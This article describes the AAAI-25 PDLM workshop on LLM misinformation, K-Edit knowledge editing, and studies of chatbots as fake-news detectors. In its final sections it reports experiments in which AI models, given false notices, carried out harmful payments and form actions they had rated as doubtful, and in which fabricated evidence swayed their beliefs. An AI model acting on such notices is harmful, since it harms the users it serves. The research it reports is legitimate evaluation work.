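# PDLM 2025: the AAAI-25 workshop on preventing and detecting LLM misinformation

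## What the workshop's documents show

PDLM 2025, the workshop on Preventing and Detecting LLM Misinformation, was a half-day meeting about false content that large language models produce. It took place in Philadelphia on the afternoon of 3 March 2025, as part of AAAI-25, the 39th annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organizers announced that it would be partly in person and partly online. AAAI (2024) listed it as W19 of 49 workshops over two days. The name ends in "LLM Misinformation" on the workshop's own site and "LLM Generated Misinformation" in AAAI's listing, so anyone searching for the workshop's papers has to try both.

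A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. LLMs tend to produce likely sentences, which are often true, but the basic procedure doesn't check them against the facts. Researchers call a model's fluent statement a hallucination when it is false or its sources don't support it. For example, a student who asks a chatbot for references on sleep and memory might get a citation, complete with volume and page numbers, to a journal article that doesn't exist.

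Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Someone who forwards a post claiming that garlic cures the flu, and believes it, is spreading misinformation. Disinformation requires intent to deceive, as when a campaign worker invents a news report of a rival's arrest and posts it the night before the vote.

Hallucinations do not clearly belong under either heading, because a chatbot that invents a reference is neither lying nor honestly mistaken in the way a person would be. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, used a working definition of misinformation as "any content that contradicts the best available evidence" and so counted hallucinations as a distinct form of it. The PDLM organizers published no definition, but they must have had a similarly broad one in mind, because their list of topics starts with hallucination and goes on to fake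 news. The drawback of such a broad definition is that it covers problems that need different solutions, since stopping a chatbot from inventing references does nothing about users who deliberately ask it for fake news reports.

### The organizers and an earlier tutorial

Six academics organized the workshop. Xuming Hu and Hui Xiong were then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), Jing Ma at Hong Kong Baptist University, Kai Shu at Emory University, Philip S. Yu at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Aiwei Liu at Tsinghua University.

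Their research covers most of the topics in the workshop's title. Hu and Liu work on prevention. Both co-wrote *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues), which argues for preventing false output because older detection methods cope badly with text that is highly plausible and spreads quickly across languages. Shu has worked on both using LLMs against misinformation and countering the misinformation they write. *Combating misinformation in the age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2024) examines both questions. Ma studies rumors on social media, including what the pattern of replies and reposts can reveal about a claim. Yu and Xiong specialize in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and their interests extend well beyond misinformation. Xiong also sat on the organizing committee of a workshop on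 urban planning that met on the same day.

In July 2024, Liu, Hu and Qiang Sheng, of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, prepared a half-day tutorial for SIGIR, a conference on search and information retrieval, in Washington, D.C. The tutorial, *Preventing and Detecting Misinformation Generated by Large Language Models*, had nearly the same title as the workshop and was a clear forerunner of its program. Most of the technical topics carried over, and two of the three people who prepared it went on to organize PDLM, whose call closed five months after the tutorial. The workshop's organizers do not mention the tutorial as their starting point.

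The tutorial's authors split the field into things to do before a model produces a falsehood and things to do afterwards. They divided prevention into three kinds of work:

- **Improving what the model knows.** Developers can build more truthful training data. They can use knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact that a trained model states without retraining the whole model. Or they can leave the model alone and supply it with relevant documents when a question comes in, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.
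- **Improving how the model uses what it knows.** Here the authors put changes to the way a model picks its next word, further training that favors factual answers, and training on inputs designed to trip the model up.
- **Safety alignment**, meaning training that makes a model less willing to help with harmful requests, such as a request for disinformation.

Detection had two branches. One was detecting whether a machine wrote a text. A developer can plant a watermark, a statistical signal that a later test picks up, or an investigator can look for signs of machine authorship in text that has no planted signal. The other was detecting whether the text is false. Evidence that a machine wrote a text is not direct evidence about its truth, since a chatbot's correct weather summary can carry a watermark, while a lie typed by hand has none.

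The tutorial's schedule had 70 minutes on prevention and 75 on detection. Only the last 15 minutes of the detection part dealt specifically with false content written by LLMs, the topic where prevention and detection overlap. Liu taught the watermarking session and all of the prevention half, partly standing in for Hu, who had a visa problem.

### The call for papers

The PDLM organizers invited papers on 14 topics, which they left as one undivided list. Sorted by the tutorial's scheme, with a further group for social questions, the topics look like this:

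| Group | Topics in the call |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Finding and reducing hallucinations; alignment techniques; editing and improving a model's knowledge |
| Detection | Watermarks; detection of AI-generated text; fake news detection using LLMs; fact-checking combined with LLMs; misinformation that mixes text with other media; misinformation across languages; benchmarks and metrics |
| Social effects | Effects of LLM misinformation on society; responsible deployment; ethics; cooperation between people and AI against misinformation |

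Some of the placements are debatable. Fact-checking can count as prevention if it stops a false answer before a user sees it, and work on hallucinations involves both detecting and reducing them. But detection has the most entries under any reasonable sorting. The social topics and those on other media and other languages are new compared with the tutorial's outline.

"Fake news detection using LLMs" also goes beyond the workshop's title, because it can include using a model to judge claims written entirely by people. At least two accepted papers closely fit the listed topics: K-Edit, a method for correcting facts that a model states, and a study of LLMs as misinformation detectors.

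Authors could submit a full paper of up to eight pages or a short one of up to four, not counting references, through the OpenReview website. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The organizers promised that at least two members of the program committee would review each paper for originality, relevance, technical soundness and clarity. They did not publish the committee members' names.

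Submissions closed on 10 December 2024, about two weeks later than at several other AAAI-25 workshops. The organizers set 5 January 2025 for decisions, which left 26 days for reviewing over the new year, and 20 January for final versions. Acceptance at PDLM therefore probably means little more than that a couple of specialists read a paper fairly quickly and found it sound and relevant.

The organizers wanted work that no other conference had published, though they allowed authors to submit the same paper elsewhere at the same time. The rule benefits authors but makes the workshop's program harder to reconstruct, since a paper first shown at PDLM could later be published at another conference with no mention of the workshop.

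### The planned afternoon

The published timetable covers three hours. It has the length of each part but no clock times:

| Part | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Welcome and introduction | 15 |
| Keynote by Hui Xiong | 30 |
| Oral presentations of papers | 45 |
| Coffee break and posters | 30 |
| Panel discussion | 45 |
| General discussion and closing remarks | 15 |

Xiong was an organizer and the only invited speaker listed on the site. The organizers did not publish a title or abstract for the keynote, and Xiong's interests are too broad to infer its subject from them. They also did not name the panelists or the panel's topic. This gap matters because the panel and closing discussion made up a third of the afternoon and would have been a natural place for the social questions in the call.

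The 45 minutes for oral papers would have fit only three talks at 15 minutes each, a common length for workshop talks. Any other accepted papers would have had to share the half-hour of posters and coffee. The timetable shows only what was planned, not who attended, how many people joined online, or whether the sessions ran as scheduled.

### Missing records

Workshop organizers usually fill such gaps afterwards. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata and colleagues), a collection of the chairs' accounts in AAAI's magazine, notes that PDLM's organizers filed no formal report. Its entry for PDLM, listed as W19, contains only that note and the call's three introductory paragraphs, still worded as a plan ("This workshop will bring together researchers"). The chairs of several other workshops, including those on AI for public missions, deployable AI and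 privacy-preserving AI, also filed no reports.

There is no public count of PDLM's submissions or acceptances, and its site has no list of accepted papers. A report could have preserved more, as the entry just before PDLM's shows. That entry, for W18, on living alongside superintelligent AI, records that the organizers accepted 12 papers and that authors presented eight of them as talks. It also includes the keynote speakers' arguments, the panel's subject and the prizewinners.

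The call and the timetable also don't mention a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data and the organizers score them all in the same way. Shared tasks matter for this subject because detectors' accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other if one team tests on student essays and another on news reports. *Shared Tasks on AI-Generated Content (text and image) Detection @ DEFACTIFY* (Das, 2024) announced contests in spotting machine-made text and images for another AAAI-25 workshop, DEFACTIFY.

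Other 2025 workshops on related subjects left much fuller records. GenAIDetect met in Abu Dhabi on 19 January at COLING, a conference on computational linguistics. In *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on GenAI Content Detection*, Alam, Nakov and colleagues (2025) report 20 submissions, 11 acceptances and three shared tasks that drew 31 papers from competing teams. The volume also includes an abstract of the keynote. DISMISS-FAKE met in Hannover on 14 March, eleven days after PDLM, at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. Its public list of *Accepted papers* has only five entries, including one on whether LLMs can recognize disinformation that they wrote themselves. Yet Rudra, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) published its proceedings, *Disinformation, Misinformation and Learning in the Age of Generative AI*, with an account of the talks and of what participants discussed, including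 the demands of the European Union's Digital Services Act. Size therefore doesn't explain the difference between DISMISS-FAKE's record and PDLM's. MisD met in Copenhagen on 23 June at ICWSM, AAAI's own conference on the web and social media. Its organizers announced no shared task that year, but they posted the slides afterwards and planned to publish the papers, according to the workshop's page, *1st Workshop on Misinformation Detection in the Era of LLMs* (2025).

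PDLM's site does not mention a later edition. MisD's organizers scheduled a second workshop, *The 2nd Workshop on Misinformation Detection in the Era of LLMs*, for 26 May 2026 and added a shared task. Teams had to identify plausible but false stories about finance without consulting outside sources.

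## An experiment on correcting what a model states as fact

Two known PDLM papers deal with errors that come from the model itself, and both are about knowledge editing, the correction of single facts in a trained model. One is *Editing large language models via adaptive gradient guidance*, by Xiaojie Gu and seven colleagues, two of whom, Aiwei Liu and Xuming Hu, also organized the workshop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite it as a PDLM paper in the current version of *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* The gradients in the title are the values a training program uses to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

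The other paper is about K-Edit, a method that Elan Markowitz of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute developed with colleagues at Amazon and UCLA. Cohen (2025) announced the paper as a PDLM paper in *ISI @ AAAI-25*, six days before the workshop.

### The prime minister's spouse

*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer editing a model that names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister so that it names Rishi Sunak instead. The edited model names Sunak when asked who the prime minister is, and even before the edit it could say that Sunak is married to Akshata Murty. But when asked for the prime minister's spouse, it may still answer Carrie Johnson. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the example was already out of date by the time of the workshop.

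That is a multi-hop question, one whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. The model's answers were out of date but consistent before the edit, and now they contradict each other. A user who sees only the answer about the spouse cannot tell that anyone corrected anything.

Knowledge graphs don't have this problem. A knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, is a database of facts stored as subject, relation and object. A program can find the prime minister's spouse without a separate entry by looking up the prime minister and then that person's spouse. Once an editor updates the prime minister, the program finds the right spouse too. K-Edit uses a knowledge graph to find the facts that should change along with an edit, and edits those into the model too.

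### How the method works

An edit $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$ replaces the old object $o$ with the new one $o^*$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$. Here the edit is (United Kingdom, prime minister, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak). A template turns the subject and relation into an unfinished sentence, "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", which the edited model should complete with Sunak's name.

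To change the weights, K-Edit relies on an existing algorithm called MEMIT. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation, a list of numbers that the layers above use. MEMIT takes the activation $h^L$ of the subject's last token ("Kingdom") at a chosen layer $L$, and searches for a small change $\delta$ that makes the new answer as probable as possible:

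$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \log P_{h^L+\delta}\left(o^* \mid x_j, t_r(s)\right)$$

Here $t_r(s)$ is the unfinished sentence, and $x_1$ to $x_P$ are different snippets placed before it so that the edit doesn't depend on one exact context. A penalty keeps $\delta$ small.

So far nothing in the model has changed permanently. MEMIT next divides $\delta$ about equally among several layers, which gives each fact $i$ a share $r_i$ in each layer. In each of those layers it adds to one weight matrix the correction $D$ that minimizes

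$$\sum_{i \in \text{edited}} \|D k_i - r_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \in \text{others}} \|D k_i\|^2$$

where $k_i$ is the input that the matrix receives for fact $i$. The first sum pushes the output for the edited facts toward the new answers. The second holds the output for a sample of other facts where it was. Since all the edits go into one calculation, MEMIT can apply thousands of them together.

K-Edit runs MEMIT once for the original edit and then adds a second round. It looks up Sunak in the knowledge graph and finds (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty). It then builds the sentence "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" and edits the model to complete it with "Akshata Murty". Editing in the fact about Sunak directly would achieve nothing, because the model already has it. The new sentence leaves out his name, so the model has to rely on the fact added in the first round. K-Edit also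 treats "United Kingdom Prime Minister" as the subject, so MEMIT works on the token "Minister" this time. This is meant to tie the spouse to the office instead of adding another separate fact about the country.

Markowitz and colleagues build such sentences from two templates per relation, one for a sentence ("The spouse of … is") and one for a phrase ("the spouse of …"), and nest the phrases inside each other. With 50 relations, this takes 100 templates for chains of any length, whereas a separate template for each combination would take 2,500 for two-step chains alone.

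Accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 14.5% to 12.6% when the researchers computed both rounds of edits at the same time instead of one after the other. They suspect that the second edit changes Johnson's spouse if the model still has Johnson as prime minister.

### What the experiments found

The main test used MQuAKE, a set of 3,000 English questions that take two to four steps to answer. Each comes with one to four edits that are plausible but untrue. One question asks where the broadcaster of *True Detective* has its headquarters, after edits that move the show from HBO to ABC and ABC from New York to Los Angeles. Markowitz and colleagues applied the edits for one question at a time to two small and fairly old models. They compared K-Edit with MEMIT alone and with three other ways of changing weights: ordinary further training with a limit on how much the weights can change (FT-W),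 a second network that learns to turn training signals into cleaner edits (MEND), and a predecessor of MEMIT that edits a single layer (ROME).

| Model | Method | Correct, answering directly (%) | Correct, reasoning step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | No edit, original answers | 43.4 | 42.1 |
| | K-Edit | 14.5 | 17.0 |
| | MEND | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| | MEMIT | 8.1 | 12.3 |
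| | ROME | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| | FT-W | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Falcon (7 billion weights) | No edit, original answers | 38.1 | 43.3 |
| | K-Edit | 11.1 | 18.4 |
| | MEMIT | 5.9 | 12.6 |

K-Edit clearly improves on MEMIT, and on Falcon it nearly doubles the score for direct answers. But GPT-J still gets about six questions in seven wrong after K-Edit. The unedited model scored 43.4% on the original facts, which is a rough ceiling, and K-Edit closes less than a fifth of the gap between MEMIT and that ceiling. GPT-J did somewhat better, with 22.4% right, on questions that involve only one edit, which are closer to an ordinary correction.

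K-Edit's second round of edits can include the link that a question asks about, so its higher score might only reflect having been given the answers. When the researchers removed those links, GPT-J's score dropped from 14.5% to 11.5%, still above MEMIT's 8.1%. About half of the gain therefore did not depend on having seen the relevant link. This suggests that editing in a few related facts makes the original edit work better in general, although the researchers don't establish why.

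They also ran the standard tests for edits on 10,000 examples from another dataset, MultiCounterFact. The overall score combines whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, whether that holds when the prompt is reworded, and whether similar facts about other subjects stay the same. With 1,000 edits applied at once, K-Edit scored 90.6 and MEMIT 90.5, while ROME fell to 60.3, so K-Edit's extra edits did no visible harm. But the researchers did not test multi-hop questions on a model with 1,000 edits, so their evidence that K-Edit scales comes only from the easier tests. The gap between 90.6 on those tests and 14.5% on MQuAKE also shows that an edited model can score high on the standard tests and still get most multi-hop questions wrong.

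K-Edit added only facts one step beyond each edit, and only those about the new object. After an edit that moved ABC to Los Angeles, for example, it would add facts about Los Angeles but not about the shows that ABC broadcasts, even though the *True Detective* question starts from a show. Markowitz and colleagues expect that adding more context in both directions would help. They had only English data and tested no model above 7 billion weights.

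### Does editing prevent misinformation?

The K-Edit experiments show that a model can be more consistent about a fact someone chose to insert, and in MQuAKE the inserted facts are false. The experiments don't test whether K-Edit reduces misinformation, although Cohen presented it under the heading "Editing AI Knowledge to Prevent Misinformation" and quoted Markowitz calling it "crucial for reducing misinformation".

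Before an edit can remove a falsehood, someone has to know that the model is wrong and have a correct source, and K-Edit supplies neither. It treats the knowledge graph as true, so if the entry for Sunak's spouse were wrong, K-Edit would add that error to the model too. The mistake must also be expressible as a subject, relation and object. If a chatbot invents a journal article, there is no single wrong object for a developer to replace, and the chatbot could invent a different article later.

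"Prevent" is also a slightly odd word for editing. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses "prevention" for changes to data or training that make hallucinations less likely, and "mitigation" for repairs to an output that already contains one. The SIGIR tutorial counted editing as prevention, but in practice somebody has to spot an error before anyone can fix it for later users.

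Editing a model to correct a known error may not work, even when the source is right. Huang and colleagues, who include the PDLM organizer Kai Shu, pointed out that the usual tests don't check whether a model was wrong to begin with. On three common datasets, Llama 2 answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit. They therefore collected questions that each of three models got wrong and tested seven editing methods on them. MEMIT, which had scored around 95% or more on the older datasets, did much worse. On multi-hop questions, most methods left the models less accurate than they were before editing. The exception was the simplest method, which puts the correct fact into the prompt without changing the weights, and it helped only marginally. Models corrected this way also tended to abandon the right answer when a user kept insisting that it was wrong.

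Earlier text in a conversation can also undo an edit. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, give the example of a model edited to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon. If the conversation has already mentioned the iPhone, the model may go back to saying Apple. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and counted a success only if the model gave the new answer and never mentioned the old one. The success rate was 90.9% with no earlier text, 72.7% after a sentence containing a word closely related to the old answer, and 46.4% after a sentence that named the old answer.

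This is a serious problem for the use that Cohen describes, because people who believe an outdated claim are likely to mention it in their questions. Park and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the texts that MEMIT puts before its sentences during editing (the $x_j$ above), which start with words like "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. Their method, CoRE, uses texts that mention the subject and the old and new answers, and penalizes differences in how the model represents the fact after each one. CoRE raised the 72.7% to 83.1% and the 46.4% to 55.4%. They did not test K-Edit, but it probably has the same weakness because it makes all its edits with MEMIT.

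Editing works just as well for inserting false facts. If K-Edit makes a true correction more consistent, it should do the same for a planted lie, so Markowitz and colleagues seem too quick in seeing no major ethical drawbacks to their method. Park and colleagues do warn that people could use editing to produce misleading content.

### Editing and its alternatives in 2026

Later work has improved on MEMIT without solving the problem that K-Edit addressed. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of updating five models with new results from cancer trials, such as the finding that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer. They applied 283 updates in weekly batches, then tested each with the original question, a reworded version, the comparison in reverse order, an open-ended comparison, and a request for a treatment recommendation.

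The best editing method, MEMOIR, stores its edits in an added memory. It raised accuracy by 60 percentage points on the original question and 51 on the reworded one, but by only 14 on the reversed comparison, and not at all on the open-ended comparison or the recommendation. Further training on the new facts gained less at first (49 points on average) and slightly more on the reversed comparison (19 points), but also made no meaningful difference on the two open-ended tasks. MEMIT gained 21 points on the original question and badly damaged the models' other answers. Repeated updating also reduced the better methods' accuracy, and MEMOIR lost 32 points on earlier updates as new ones were added. On a separate set of general facts from Wikidata, MEMIT again improved direct recall but did not improve answers to multi-hop questions.

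The main alternative is retrieval, which adds documents to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In Thede and colleagues' test, a standard keyword search did surprisingly badly, raising scores on the original question by only 11 points. It put the right document among its top three results only about 40% of the time. When the researchers gave the models the correct evidence directly, scores rose by roughly 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, including those where editing had failed. So the models could use a new fact when it was in the prompt, and much of the difficulty was in finding it. These were small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and the result may be a poor guide to how well the strongest current systems search.

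Editing avoids some drawbacks of retrieval. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) lists these as dependence on search quality, the limited amount of text that a model can take in, and slower, more complicated systems. An edited model works with existing software without other changes. This is an advantage where a model has to run without access to outside documents, but a narrow one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence that edits become less reliable when people ask natural questions, when the model answers in its own words, and when edits are made one after another.

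According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), the most promising approaches to hallucination in general combine retrieval with further training and with prompts or reasoning steps that lead a model to more accurate answers. A developer who wants a chatbot to name the current prime minister's spouse would probably do best to give it an up-to-date page to read.

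## Experiments on using language models to judge claims

The call for papers also invited work on using language models to judge whether claims are true. The only known PDLM paper to test this, *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2023), compares five chatbots with small detectors trained for the task. Its five authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite it as a PDLM paper in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*. Three of them co-wrote the study and a fourth, Philip S. Yu, helped organize the workshop, so they are likely to be right. The study first appeared in November 2023, but the current text includes models from early 2024.

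### What the chatbots saw

The chatbots, all now obsolete, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and four open models with six or seven billion weights: ChatGLM3, Qwen1.5, Mistral and Vicuna. Chen and colleagues tested them on eight labelled collections of news items and social media posts. For three collections, they gave the models only the text. FND23 has 1,720 English headlines and claims from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. FakeNewsNet has 23,196 stories from 2015 to 2017, mostly about politics and entertainment, and LTCR has 2,287 longer Chinese texts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The other five collections come from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, and include replies.

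Under the basic prompt, the models had to answer with only a 1 if the item was true or a 0 if it was false. Other versions added a definition of fake news, a list of typical faults such as missing sources or doctored images, or an instruction to think step by step. Step-by-step prompts usually help by getting models to write out their reasoning, but here the models could still answer only 1 or 0. The instruction didn't reliably improve the scores, but this is weak evidence about reasoning.

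For text, the small detectors were a simple neural network (MLP) and EANN, a network designed to detect signs of fake news that hold across different events. Both used text that BERT, a 2018 language model, had converted into numbers. Chen and colleagues trained them on 70% of each collection and tested them on a separate 20%. The chatbots had no such training, so the systems being compared differ in training as much as in size.

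### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector labels correctly. If 5 claims out of 100 are false, a detector that calls every claim true has 95% accuracy but catches no falsehoods. A detector that flags ten claims, including four of the five false ones, raises six false alarms and misses one falsehood. Its accuracy is only 93%, but it is clearly more useful.

F1 brings out the difference. For the false claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false (4 of 10), and recall is the share of false claims that the detector flags (4 of 5). F1 combines them:

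$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0 for false claims. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for false claims and the F1 for true ones, is 0.75 for the useful detector and 0.49 for the one that flags nothing.

The table shows some of the study's results on text alone, including the highest macro-F1 that any chatbot reached on each collection.

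| Collection | Detector | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FND23 | EANN | 89.2 | 47.3 |
| | MLP | 85.9 | 55.8 |
| | Vicuna, step-by-step prompt | 89.1 | 47.1 |
| | Mistral, basic prompt | 80.6 | 61.7 |
| FakeNewsNet | EANN | 83.2 | 75.5 |
| | Mistral, prompt listing typical faults | 83.6 | 50.4 |
| | Mistral, step-by-step prompt | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| LTCR | EANN | 95.4 | 94.2 |
| | Qwen, basic prompt | 90.8 | 85.8 |

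Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots with well-designed prompts can match the small detectors on text. They cite Vicuna on FND23 and Mistral on FakeNewsNet as examples, but both do much worse on macro-F1.

FND23 has the opposite imbalance to the example above, with 1,373 false items and 347 true ones. If a detector with accuracy $a$ misclassifies every item in the rarer class, its F1 is 0 for that class and $2a/(1+a)$ for the common one, so its macro-F1 is $a/(1+a)$. Vicuna's accuracy of 0.8905 gives 0.471, exactly the macro-F1 reported. Vicuna therefore seems to have recognized none of the true items, and labelling every item false would have scored just as well. Chen and colleagues blame the imbalance for the chatbots' low scores and write that small models avoid the problem because they are trained, but EANN, one of the small models, scored almost the same as Vicuna on FND23.

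Mistral with the basic prompt had the highest macro-F1 of these systems on FND23, but the chatbots scored clearly lower than the other systems on the other two collections. The chatbots' scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried three wordings of each prompt and reported the best.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. Of the three "fake" items in the study's sample prompt, one says there is no evidence that a Covid-19 vaccine caused an actor's death, and another says that a celebrity died of heart disease and not from the vaccine. The label seems to apply to the rumor that each article debunks. A chatbot that correctly called such a headline true would be marked wrong, whereas a trained detector could learn that headlines of this kind count as fake. One of the three chatbot errors that the researchers analyze seems to involve the same problem, because the headline is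 about a Covid survivor correcting a misleading tweet.

### Turning a reply thread into text

Replies can be useful evidence because people often challenge a false post. Some detectors therefore use propagation, the pattern of replies and reposts through which a claim spreads. Chen and colleagues gave the chatbots each post alone, then with its comments, and then with the structure of the thread as well. They described the structure by giving every comment an ID and listing who replied to whom, as in "id1 replied to id2". Another version listed the comments as the nodes of a graph and the replies as its edges.

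This written version keeps the thread's structure in principle, but a chatbot has to rebuild it by matching IDs that may be thousands of words apart. A graph network, the type of small detector used in this part of the study, receives the links directly and passes information along them. Bi-GCN passes it both down from the post to the replies and back up. The written version also leaves out when each reply appeared and who wrote it. Long threads didn't fit either. Covid posts in one Twitter collection averaged about 1,000 comments each, or some 79,000 tokens, but Vicuna could take in only 4,096, so the researchers had to cut off the rest.

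| Collection | Bi-GCN, macro-F1 (%) | Best chatbot, macro-F1 (%) | What that chatbot saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 79.6 | 60.5 (Mistral) | Thread as a graph |
| Twitter, Covid-19 | 74.4 | 60.6 (Mistral) | Comments and reply list |
| CED (Weibo) | 93.2 | 80.1 (Qwen) | Comments only |
| Weibo, Covid-19 | 90.3 | 68.1 (ChatGLM3) | Comments only |
| PHEME5 (Twitter, five news events) | 79.7 | 57.6 (GPT-3.5) | Thread as a graph |

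Random guessing would score about 50%. Adding comments usually improved the chatbots' accuracy, but adding the reply structure often lowered it. Qwen's accuracy on CED rose from 48% with the post alone to 80% with comments, then fell to 72% with the reply list and 56% with the graph version.

Training made more difference than prompts. The researchers trained Llama 2, another model with seven billion weights, on the same data as the small detectors. Its accuracy on PHEME5 with the full thread rose from 44% to 88%, above Bi-GCN's 81%. But the trained model reached 83% from the post alone, so the thread added only about five points. On the three smallest collections, its accuracy stayed 11 to 24 points below Bi-GCN's.

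The study suggests keeping the existing small detectors and using LLMs to improve their input, for example by replacing BERT with a newer model for converting text into numbers. This raised the MLP's macro-F1 on FakeNewsNet from 71.3% to 79.1%, but it cut Bi-GCN's accuracy on CED from 93% to at most 61%. On LTCR, both text detectors then scored 100%, which is high enough to suggest a flaw in the data.

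An LLM can also invent comments from imaginary readers. GenFEND, a detector that used such comments, was more accurate than Bi-GCN on four of the five social media collections. Wei and colleagues describe later methods that simulate a story's spread when a new topic has few real reactions. But invented comments contain no new facts about the event and can only reflect what the LLM already associates with that sort of claim.

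### What scores on old claims can show

A good score shows that a detector can reproduce the labels on past claims from one source. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can judge new stories. The test claims and their verdicts may even have been in a chatbot's training data. Xu and Yan (2025), in *TripleFact*, warn that such memorization inflates scores for fake news detection. FND23 is vulnerable to this problem because its claims come from public fact-checking sites. One precaution is to use new claims. FEVER (2025), a workshop on automated fact-checking, had a new test set labelled for that year's contest in verifying real-world claims.

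Old labels can also go out of date, and Chen and colleagues found chatbots misjudging FakeNewsNet stories whose truth had changed since publication.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm a detector prevents. A mistake about a celebrity rumor counts as much as a mistake about a dangerous cure, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the detector. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-checks by LLMs sometimes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

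### False evidence and newer judges

More recent models separate bare false claims from real news fairly well. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate the credibility of news items from September 2024 onwards on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o-mini gave credible news an average of 5.2 and fact-checked falsehoods 2.8, and the two open models showed similar gaps. These are small models, and the averages can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures above.

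Falsehoods that come with convincing evidence are a harder test. For *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims, from flat contradictions to subtle distortions. It then drafted evidence for each claim, checked the drafts for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote them over several rounds. The models under test rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are average scores for the subtle distortions:

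| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence after three rounds | Same evidence, with a warning by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 | 2.71 |

GPT-5 was more skeptical of the bare claims than GPT-3.5 was, but almost as convinced by the polished evidence. Reasoning didn't help either, since Qwen-turbo reached only 3.36 on the same evidence with its reasoning mode off.

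The rises in belief may not all be failures. The models had only the claim and the evidence to go on, and human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. A careful person with no way to check would probably also have believed the claims more. Still, scores near 4 mean that the models came to believe the claims when they could have withheld judgment. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to 800 requests for practical advice, often from cautious to risky.

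The warnings in the last column come from a remedy called Deceptive Intent Shielding, in which another model reads the evidence first and adds a note about what it seems designed to make the reader believe. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective notes, but it had also written the fake evidence. When GPT-5 wrote the notes, its own score fell only to 3.37. The main results cover only false claims, so they don't show whether the notes would make a model just as suspicious of honest evidence. Wan and colleagues checked that GPT-5 could tell what the evidence was for, and it classed about 99% of it as supporting the claim, but this doesn't distinguish fake evidence from honest evidence, which also supports its claim.

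Language models can judge a claim skeptically and still act on it. In their main experiment, Kanaan and colleagues prepared 196 false notices, such as demands for payment or changes to a schedule, each with a genuine counterpart. Five models rated every notice and then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars. Even when they had rated a notice 3 or lower out of 7, the four open models carried out the harmful action 63% to 99% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 27% of the time. It acted on none of the notices asking for payments or login details, but it acted on 48% of those about logistics, which it had given an average rating of 1.7.

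Part of this is obedience, since the user had asked for the action. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell by nearly half, but so did legitimate ones. Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the model wasn't asked for a rating first, so tests that include this step probably make models look safer than they are.

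Kanaan and colleagues tried several remedies. A short advance warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut its completion of genuine tasks from 89% to 48%. Adding examples of misleading messages worked no better than the warning alone. Training was more promising. After Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, was trained to refuse false notices and act on genuine ones, its harmful actions on 204 real scam messages and false claims fell from 78% to 27%, with almost no loss on genuine tasks. But in those trials the model had to give a rating first. Without that step, the trained model still carried out 71% of the harmful actions, compared with 92% before training.

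## Studies of deliberate misuse and of tracing machine-written text

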